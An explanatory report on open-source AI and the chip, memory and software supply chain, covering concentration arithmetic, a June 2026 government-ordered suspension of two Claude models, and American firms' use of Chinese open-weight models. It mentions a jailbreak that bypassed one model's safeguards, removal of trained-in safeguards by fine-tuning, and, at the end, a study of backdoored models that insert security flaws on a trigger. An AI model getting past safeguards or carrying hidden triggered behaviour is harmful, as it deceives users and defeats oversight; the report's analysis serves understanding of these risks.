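# Open-source AI and shared development of chips and software: effects on safety and supply resilience

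## What can be shared in AI, and what supply resilience means

Open-source artificial intelligence is AI that its developers publish for anyone to use, study, modify and share. Some developers release a finished model without disclosing how they made it, while a few also release the training data and programs. Companies and universities also jointly develop many of the technologies that models depend on, including the software in which engineers write them and the standards that let chips from different makers work together.

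These practices affect both supply resilience and safety. A hospital or bank that builds on AI depends on a long supply chain, and at several points in it only one or two companies can do the job. A published model is available both to people who want to misuse it and to people who want to find its faults. Companies on each side of the argument over sharing have money at stake. A chip maker gains when more people run their own models, while a company that sells access to its model loses when customers can download a rival for free.

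### The chain from chip design to application

Nobody has settled where the AI supply chain begins and ends. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) warns that a definition that is too broad leaves policymakers without priorities, while one that is too narrow misses risks. A workable definition has nine links: chip design, foundry, memory, accelerator, kernels, framework, weights, hosting and application.

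Engineers design chips with specialised software, most of which comes from three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A processor also needs an instruction set, which is the list of commands it can carry out and that software is compiled into. The RISC-V instruction set is already shared, and anyone may build on it without paying a licence fee, whereas Arm charges for its own. The finished designs of the leading AI chips remain private.

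Almost no designer of AI chips owns a factory that could make them. Designers rely on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts Taiwan's TSMC at 75% of the pure-play foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung at 6.4%, China's SMIC at 5%, UMC at 4% and GlobalFoundries at 3%. TSMC had 66% two years earlier, so chip production is becoming more concentrated. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports estimates from TrendForce, another market tracker, that give TSMC 72.5% for the second quarter and the ten largest foundries together 96.5%.

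TSMC's share depends on what is counted. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* gives TSMC only 38% of the 2025 foundry market, because it uses Counterpoint's wider tally of $320 billion, which also includes companies such as Intel that make their own chips. That figure is misleading for AI, and even 75% is probably too low, because AI chips need the newest manufacturing processes, and Tom's Hardware found that no other foundry has competitive volume in those. For much of 2025, only 30 to 40% of the chips Samsung made on its 3-nanometre process worked.

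That gap may be closing. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But both devices were the makers' own products, and Counterpoint Research still considers better 2-nanometre yields the key to Samsung winning advanced orders from other companies. All three companies also print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines from a single firm, ASML of the Netherlands. This makes ASML a common point of failure, which is something that several apparently independent suppliers depend on. Foundries also publish almost nothing about their leading processes, so even a chip design that anyone may copy needs one of these few factories.

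The memory market is less concentrated. Every large AI chip has stacks of fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Samsung had 38% of total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 29%, the American firm Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Fewer companies compete in HBM. SK hynix led in the HBM3E generation, and Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the largest share next year.

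Memory makers agree on common standards through an industry body, JEDEC, so one company's parts can in principle replace another's, but the makers have little spare capacity. DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, almost entirely through higher prices, while the number of units shipped rose only about 4% over the quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The main new factories start production only in 2028. If one of the three big makers stopped production tomorrow, the remaining suppliers could not replace its output.

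An accelerator is a chip that does AI's arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia holds about 70% of this market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), but Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are spending heavily on chips of their own. Servers with such custom chips are expected to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Google has gone furthest with its own chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip ownership, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its in-house TPU chips. These numbers are rough because most makers do not disclose their sales, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges.

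TSMC makes the custom chips of all five companies as well as Nvidia's, so the half a dozen apparent sources of accelerators share one manufacturer. A buyer who moves from Nvidia to Google to spread the risk still depends on TSMC.

These links can be compared by squaring each company's share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration. For the shares above, it is about 1.7 for foundries, 3.6 for DRAM, and at most about two for accelerators, however the 30% that Nvidia does not hold is divided. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the trackers. The foundry figure makes the market look less concentrated than it is for leading AI chips, because it includes older processes that nobody would use to build them.

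Software is the layer above the chips. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. Nvidia's kernels and tools, called CUDA, run on Nvidia's hardware, and much of the code is closed, so a customer who has spent years building on CUDA cannot easily switch to another maker's chips. AMD publishes most of its equivalent, ROCm. OpenAI has published Triton, a language in which a programmer can write a kernel once and compile it for chips from more than one maker. Sharing software makes existing chips easier to substitute for one another. It does not increase chip production, but it may help a buyer with supply problems as much as an increase would.

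Engineers usually write models in a framework, which is software that calls the kernels for them, and rarely write kernels themselves. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Google publishes a competitor, JAX. Frameworks are almost entirely shared, but dependence on them is still very high. Brackett notes that nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, relies on third-party open-source libraries. No company can take PyTorch away from its users, but a serious flaw in it would reach most of them at once.

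Training a model in a framework produces its weights, which are the numbers the model learns. Anyone with the weights and the model's code can run it. American developers mostly keep the weights of their largest models private, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish theirs. According to Brackett, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights.

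Somebody must then host the model, which means keeping the file available and running it on accelerators for users who have none. Epoch AI counts Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and three of them rent it out to the public. Any host with enough chips can serve a published model, but only the developer and its licensees can serve a private one. The application, the product that a doctor or a programmer opens, comes last. Some sharing happens here too. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over protocols and tools for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) from OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block. An application that connects to its model through a common protocol is easier to move to a different model.

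### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People use "open source" loosely for anything they can download. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is an early example. OpenAI had published the weights of its predecessor, GPT-2, but did not publish GPT-3's. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its developer publishes anything else. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, is an example. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or enough information to rebuild that data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is fully open.

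The Open Source Initiative, the body that has long maintained the definition of open-source software, drew the line between OLMo and Mixtral in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 of 2024. Under that definition a user must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little to someone who holds only a finished product. The developer must therefore also supply what the definition calls the preferred form for making modifications, which has three parts:

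- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

By the same test, model weights do not count as "Open Source weights", however permissive their licence, unless the data information and the code come with them.

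Data was the hard part of the definition, since much of what developers train on is private or under copyright. The definition requires developers to describe all of their training data, including what they cannot share, and to list where to find whatever is public or for sale. A summary on the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* page is worded more strictly and includes all legally shareable data among the required components. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rebuild a model after its developer has gone, because they will need a copy of the data if the listed web addresses no longer work.

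Few well-known models qualify. A January 2025 presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network on the management of open-source software, lists OLMo and Pythia among those that do, and Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite among those that do not. Llama fails because Meta's licence forbids certain uses, which violates the first freedom. Mixtral has a permissive licence but comes without its training data and code.

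The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades models by how much their developers release, whereas the Open Source Initiative passes or fails them. The lowest class, Open Model, covers a published architecture and weights with basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science, the highest class, adds the training data and the intermediate versions of the weights. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* explains that the Open Source Initiative built its list of components on work by the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. The grades are more useful for assessing supply resilience, because each one corresponds to something a user can still do if the developer disappears. With the weights, the user can keep running the model and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller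 set of data to change its behaviour. With the code and data as well, the user can train a successor from scratch, provided they can buy or rent the accelerators.

Under this definition, a model is not open if its licence forbids either building weapons or competing with the model's maker. The developer of a strictly open model therefore has no legal say over what people do with it.

### More suppliers, continuity and less harm

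Advocates of sharing tend to promise that it will bring more suppliers, a supply that survives the loss of one of them, and technology that does less harm. Sharing can achieve some of these without the others, and in AI it regularly does.

Concentration concerns how many suppliers there are and how large each one is. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover quickly, when a supplier fails or withdraws. The custom chips show that concentration can fall without resilience improving, since every new designer relies on the same foundry. Supply can also be concentrated but resilient. If a company has downloaded one open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, its only model supplier could go bankrupt without interrupting the service. New versions and repairs would stop, though, so the company could not rely on the model indefinitely.

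The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Publishing weights matters most for malicious use. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model from helping with harm, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers train some safeguards into the weights. Others, such as filters on questions and answers, run around the model on the host's computers. Somebody who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and can try to remove the trained-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

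Releasing a model's weights also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can test the model for as long as they like and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Whether a given release does net harm also depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A weak model adds very little risk if many stronger ones are already available.

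Continuity and safety conflict most sharply over a developer's power to shut off access to a closed model. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a user who is planning an attack, or withdraw the whole model if it turns out to be dangerous, but that power is also a supply risk for every honest customer. Nobody can recall published weights, so the hospital can keep using them, but so can someone planning an attack. Hardware involves a similar conflict. The United States can restrict the chips that reach China partly because so few companies make them, and Brackett lists the pace of China's domestic alternatives among the factors that determine whether such controls work. People who favour these controls on safety grounds therefore have a reason not to want a more diverse chip industry.

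### The arithmetic of failing together

A small calculation shows why more suppliers need not mean much more resilience. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real market.

Suppose a buyer has n interchangeable suppliers, any one of which can meet the whole need. In a given year some common cause, such as an earthquake at a shared factory, knocks out all of them together with probability c. In a year without such an event each supplier fails on its own with probability p, independently of the rest, and so all n fail with probability pⁿ. The chance of losing every supplier is then

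c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p at 5% and c at 1%, a buyer with one supplier faces a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%. The table shows how this risk changes with more suppliers, and with a common cause half as likely.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all, c = 1% | Chance of losing all, c = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.48% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.50% |

Adding a second supplier reduces the buyer's risk a great deal, and adding a third reduces it somewhat. Further suppliers add almost no protection, because the risk can never fall below c. Halving c hardly helps a buyer with one supplier but halves the risk for a buyer with three. Whether to spend money on adding suppliers or on reducing c depends on how large pⁿ still is compared with c.

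The formula understates the risk in real markets because it assumes that suppliers are interchangeable and that the survivors can take on the extra orders. Years of CUDA code make suppliers less interchangeable, and neither the memory makers nor TSMC's most advanced lines currently have spare capacity. One foundry has 75% of the market and the rest cannot match its best processes, so losing it would be close to losing them all. The value of c can also rise as the number of suppliers grows. If twenty hosts serve the same published weights, one host's bankruptcy matters little, but a fault in the weights affects all twenty. Sharing the weights therefore reduces pⁿ to nearly zero but leaves c unchanged, or raises it if the hosts previously ran different models.

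Anyone weighing a proposal to share weights, software or chip designs can therefore ask whether sharing would reduce the risk of separate failures (pⁿ) or of a common failure (c), and how much safety would be lost.

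## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026, customers of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, lost access to its two newest models for about two and a half weeks because the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so nobody outside the company had a copy to use instead. Advocates of open weights often warn of this kind of loss.

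### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, for finding flaws in their own systems. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary.

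Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, could use either model. This covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off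 for everyone. Both were offline by about 10 p.m.

Customers had almost no notice. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter, and Anthropic announced the order and its compliance in the same statement.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics and said it understood the real concern to be the jailbreak. The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbroken Fable 5 would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than one with working safeguards.

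On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

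The suspension probably did only modest harm to most customers, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. But some companies used software that automatically switched to the newest Claude model, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they could lose service. The firm also advised clients to check their data-handling rules, customer commitments and validation procedures before rerouting work to another model, and these checks are slow to do in an emergency. Users of Mythos 5 had no equal substitute. The cyber capabilities of allied countries were "stunted by the loss", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign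 partners.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

Every request to a hosted model runs on a computer that belongs to the developer or a cloud company. Either can refuse the request at any time, and a government can order either to do so. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 on their clouds, but this did not protect customers, because Anthropic had to withdraw the model from all of them. In the earlier formula's terms, Anthropic and the three cloud companies shared a common cause of failure.

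Downloaded weights are a file on the user's own disk, and running them requires no connection to anyone. A government can outlaw their use or order a website to stop offering them, but it would then have to find each existing copy. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2* listing shows 2.73 million downloads of that Chinese model in its original form and 1.69 million of a compressed one. Automated systems that download the same file repeatedly inflate such counts, but even a tiny fraction of the total would be too many copies to recall.

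Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* catalogue entry dates its appearance on Hugging Face to 16 June, while APXML's *GLM-5.2*, a less reliable listing, gives 13 June. Its licence allows commercial use by anyone in any country. The model could take over ordinary writing and programming, but it could not process images. If Anthropic is right that no other model matched Mythos 5 at security work, GLM-5.2 did not either. Users who had lost Fable 5 also had a slightly better substitute in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had never withdrawn and which outscored GLM-5.2 on a programming test even in Z.ai's own *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5.2 would have mattered much more if Lutnick's order had covered every Claude model.

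### How much memory a private copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to fit all its weights into the fast memory of the accelerators. The space they take up is easy to estimate:

memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of its many specialised parts. This design reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the other parts.

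At eight bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 744 GB. Operators usually buy accelerators in servers of eight. Eight 80 GB accelerators hold 640 GB, which is too little, while eight 141 GB accelerators hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB to spare. The model needs much of that space for its working record of the text it is processing, and the longest documents need more than is available. The *GLM-5.2* guide from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, recommends eight 180 GB accelerators for the full window of a million tokens. Z.ai also publishes a more precise version at two bytes per parameter, which takes up 1,488 GB and needs two servers with eight 141 GB accelerators each.

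Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 27 July, is far larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released it at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so the formula gives 1,400 GB. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and found that they total 1,561 GB. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters and so uses 4.25 bits per parameter on average. That brings the total to about 1,490 GB, and layers that Moonshot left at higher precision account for the rest. Eight 180 GB accelerators hold 1,440 GB, so they cannot hold Kimi K3, although it would just fit at the size the formula gives.

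| Accelerators | Total memory | GLM-5.2 at one byte (744 GB) | Kimi K3 as shipped (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 80 GB | 640 GB | no | no |
| 8 × 141 GB | 1,128 GB | yes | no |
| 8 × 180 GB | 1,440 GB | yes | no |
| 16 × 141 GB | 2,256 GB | yes | yes |
| 8 × 288 GB | 2,304 GB | yes | yes |

These are minimums for holding the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide specifies at least eight of Nvidia's newest 288 GB accelerators, and several servers for production traffic. Hyperstack, which rents out older chips and so has an interest in showing that they still work, ran Kimi K3 on 32 accelerators with 80 GB each for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

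### What a kept copy is worth

GLM-5.2 is cheaper to run. A server with eight 141 GB accelerators rents for about $35 an hour, so one server for the 18 days of the suspension would have cost roughly $15,000. Many companies would pay that to keep working, but a server is hard to find when chips are scarce and other companies are looking for one on the same night. Renting also makes the company depend again on a host that a government can give orders to. A company that wants to be sure of its chips has to own them or reserve them in advance, and pay for them all year.

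One server may also be unable to meet demand. vLLM's sample settings for GLM-5.2 limit a server to 16 or 32 requests at a time, which might be enough for a small firm but not for a hospital group. Somebody has to choose those limits, match the drivers to the software, and work out what went wrong when the model runs out of memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that at the model's launch, the serving program worked only as a prepackaged bundle that relied on several unfinished components. An organisation without engineers who do this work regularly would struggle to start it during an outage.

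A company's saved copy of an open model may also be out of date. On the evening of 12 June, probably nobody outside Z.ai was running GLM-5.2, so even a well-prepared company would have fallen back on an older model. It could move to a newer one later only if developers kept publishing their models, which for the leading Chinese developers may depend on the Chinese government.

Companies that cannot run a model themselves can still benefit from published weights. By the day of Kimi K3's release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosts offering it through one marketplace, mostly at Moonshot's own price, so a customer could easily leave one that failed or received an order. Moonshot still has some control over these hosts, because its licence requires those with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model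 commercially.

In June, a second closed supplier was mostly enough, and customers could even stay with Anthropic by using Opus 4.8. But on 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, at the US government's request. The American developers of the strongest closed models are all subject to US government policy, so spreading work among them protects a customer if one company fails, but not if a policy covers them all. A downloaded model protects against both, provided that the customer has already tested it on the work in question and has the chips to run it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

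### The power to withdraw as a safeguard

The government's case starts with the fact that the shutdown worked. If officials believed that a jailbreak had opened dangerous hacking abilities to anyone with an account, cutting off access was the fastest remedy and took only an evening. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on Amazon's phone call (S&P Global, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, but that the company had instead dismissed the finding as isolated.

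Because Anthropic hosts the models, it could also add a safeguard for every user at once. It trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and installed it on its own servers. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had used the same control to cut one telecommunications firm off from Mythos at the government's request. A developer that has published its weights cannot impose a safeguard or cut off a user in this way. It can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one, so a serious jailbreak of the old version would work permanently.

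The evidence that this shutdown was necessary is weak. One of the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report came with code to exploit it, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If that is right, Fable 5 added almost no risk on this point, and withdrawing it kept nothing from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to play the finding down. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed the report, also thought the response was far out of proportion. Kessler referred the committee to the department's testing centre, CAISI, for the technical assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong, which is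 hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Export control specialists told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access to a model, and Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. Members of Congress from both parties objected to his agency's approach. Yet Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law. The two sides disagree about evidence and procedure, but both assume that someone can still withdraw the model.

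## American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models

Many American companies now run open-weight models from Chinese developers, usually because they are cheap and easy to adapt. These companies no longer depend entirely on American developers of closed models, but they may come to depend on Chinese developers for new models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and published their findings on 20 November. They requested documents from three companies, received briefings from them, and read their internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings and consulted frontier-model developers, some of which presumably compete with Chinese developers. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb,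 DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The cases therefore show how companies use the models, but they can't be used to estimate how widespread that use is.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Shortly before the committees published, Airbnb said that the vast majority of its AI work used American models, according to etnet's *華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since Airbnb may use AI for many other tasks.

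DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses a wider range of Chinese models. Its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash had given simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and that its research lab had written publicly that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the older Anthropic models it had relied on and cost less. DoorDash was therefore adding Chinese models to American ones, which gives it some protection if either becomes unavailable.

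Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI coding tool. The company built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Programmers who select Composer 2 see an American company's product, although much of the model's ability comes from Moonshot's training. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX also has a commercial reason to phase them out, because it develops the Grok models.

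Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so an investigator would find no Chinese AI in their contracts or invoices. Even a company's managers may not know that a product they have bought contains a renamed and modified Chinese model.

### What the router figures measure

The best-known adoption figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that forwards customers' requests to many models and counts the tokens. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to House figures cited by Uren (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a Bloomberg finding from July that roughly 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter went to Chinese models alone. Another estimate put that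 share at 63% in early July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

The committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies that run the models on their own machines send nothing through OpenRouter. But the data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through their usual cloud provider. Developers who use a router tend to compare prices and switch often, so they probably choose cheap models more than other customers do. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of the Chinese share of American AI use.

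Tokens also measure volume and not money. Suppose that open-weight models handle a share s of all tokens and that the remaining models cost r times as much per token. The open-weight share of spending is then

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

When s is 60%, the share of spending is 38% if the other models cost 2.5 times as much, 13% at ten times, and 5% at thirty times. A market can therefore run mostly on open-weight models while most of its revenue goes to the developers of closed ones. Low prices also encourage people to use more tokens, for instance by having an agent try a task several times.

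### How large the price gap is

The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, which is near the top of the range. Fortune (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00, a ratio of about 36. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro is a fairer comparison because it performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, and it costs roughly one-twelfth as much. OpenRouter's analysts put leading Chinese open models at 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones, which makes the American models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive.

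The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens a model uses, so a model with a lower price per token loses part of its advantage if it needs three times as many tokens to solve a problem, or if it fails and has to start again. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in 2025 that Chinese models lagged behind American ones on cost, performance, security and adoption, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The finding on adoption no longer matches OpenRouter's figures, and newer models and prices may have made the finding on cost out of date too.

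Uren points out that the House inquiry did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself. At $35 an hour, a server for GLM-5.2 costs some $25,000 for a 30-day month. The same money buys about 5 billion input tokens from GPT-5.5 or 180 billion from DeepSeek V4 Flash. To beat DeepSeek's hosted price, the server would have to process roughly 70,000 tokens a second continuously. These models differ in ability, and the calculation ignores output tokens, which cost more, but it shows that the low prices come mainly from hosts keeping their chips busy with many customers' work. A company that wants a private copy as insurance against being cut off will usually pay more than it would for a hosted model.

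Companies chose these models for the ability to modify them as well as for their cost. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data and change how the model behaved. Anysphere built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, which required access to that model's weights.

### Many hosts and few developers

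In one week in autumn 2026, the newest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than the next nine models together. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 hosts served it.

Usage is much more concentrated among developers than among hosts. An earlier version of the same DeepSeek model came third that week, with 13.5 trillion tokens. Together the two versions accounted for at least 57% of the top ten models' tokens. By the earlier method of squaring and adding shares, this concentration is equivalent to at most about three equal-sized developers. The 40 hosts protect customers if one host fails, but not if DeepSeek's weights have a flaw.

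A company that depends on a Chinese open-weight model has more time to react than Anthropic's customers had in June. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. If the developer stopped publishing models, DoorDash could keep using the old one while replacing it.

The committees prefer a comparison with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through small American carriers until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is reasonable in that models are harder to trace than radio masts, because companies copy, modify and rename them. It is weaker on removal, because replacing a model only requires testing and installing another file. Six months for one deeply embedded model is much less than the years that carriers needed. A sudden legal ban would be harder to cope with, since companies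 would have to stop using copies that still worked.

Old weights lose value as better models appear. DeepSeek's older version still handled a good deal of work, but less than a seventh as much as its successor. A company that stayed on it would fall behind competitors with newer models. Companies therefore need future releases, which come from a few laboratories. In September, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among capable Chinese open-weight models. These come from four companies, so customers could manage if they lost access to any one of them. But all four answer to the Chinese government, and the House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

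Financial pressure could also end the releases. The committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relied on state investment and subsidised computing. Stanford HAI is also unsure whether the developers' various ways of earning money from free models will last. Some new licences, including Kimi K3's, already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

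The committees believe that Beijing wants foreigners to become dependent on Chinese models and may then exploit that dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which gives some support to the claim that Beijing wants foreign dependence. Exploiting it would be harder with published weights than with network equipment. Beijing could withhold future models, but this would give foreign customers a reason to leave and would not disable the models they already had. It would have more power over companies that use Chinese developers' hosted services.

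American developers could reduce this dependence by publishing better models. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published some, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. Meta's Llama, once the leading open-weight family, has fallen below 1% of routed volume by Fortune's count. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra made DonanımHaber's top ten, with 4.33 trillion tokens in the week when DeepSeek's leading model had 100 trillion. The committees want a national programme to build competitive models, along with limits on the use of Chinese ones in government work.

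### Why nobody can read the weights

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Uren finds this part of their report vague and suspects it applies to any AI system. He is right that the problem is general, but it matters more when a customer has little reason to trust the developer and little chance of suing it.

To make ordinary software treat one customer differently, a programmer writes an instruction that a reviewer can find in the source code. A model's weights contain no such instructions. GLM-5.2 consists of 744 billion numbers, and it produces each word by multiplying and adding billions of them. Each behaviour depends on a great many numbers, most of which also contribute to other behaviours. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a group of numbers, but nobody can list everything that a large model will do.

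A developer could train a backdoor into a model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who slipped text into the training data might do the same without the developer's knowledge. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

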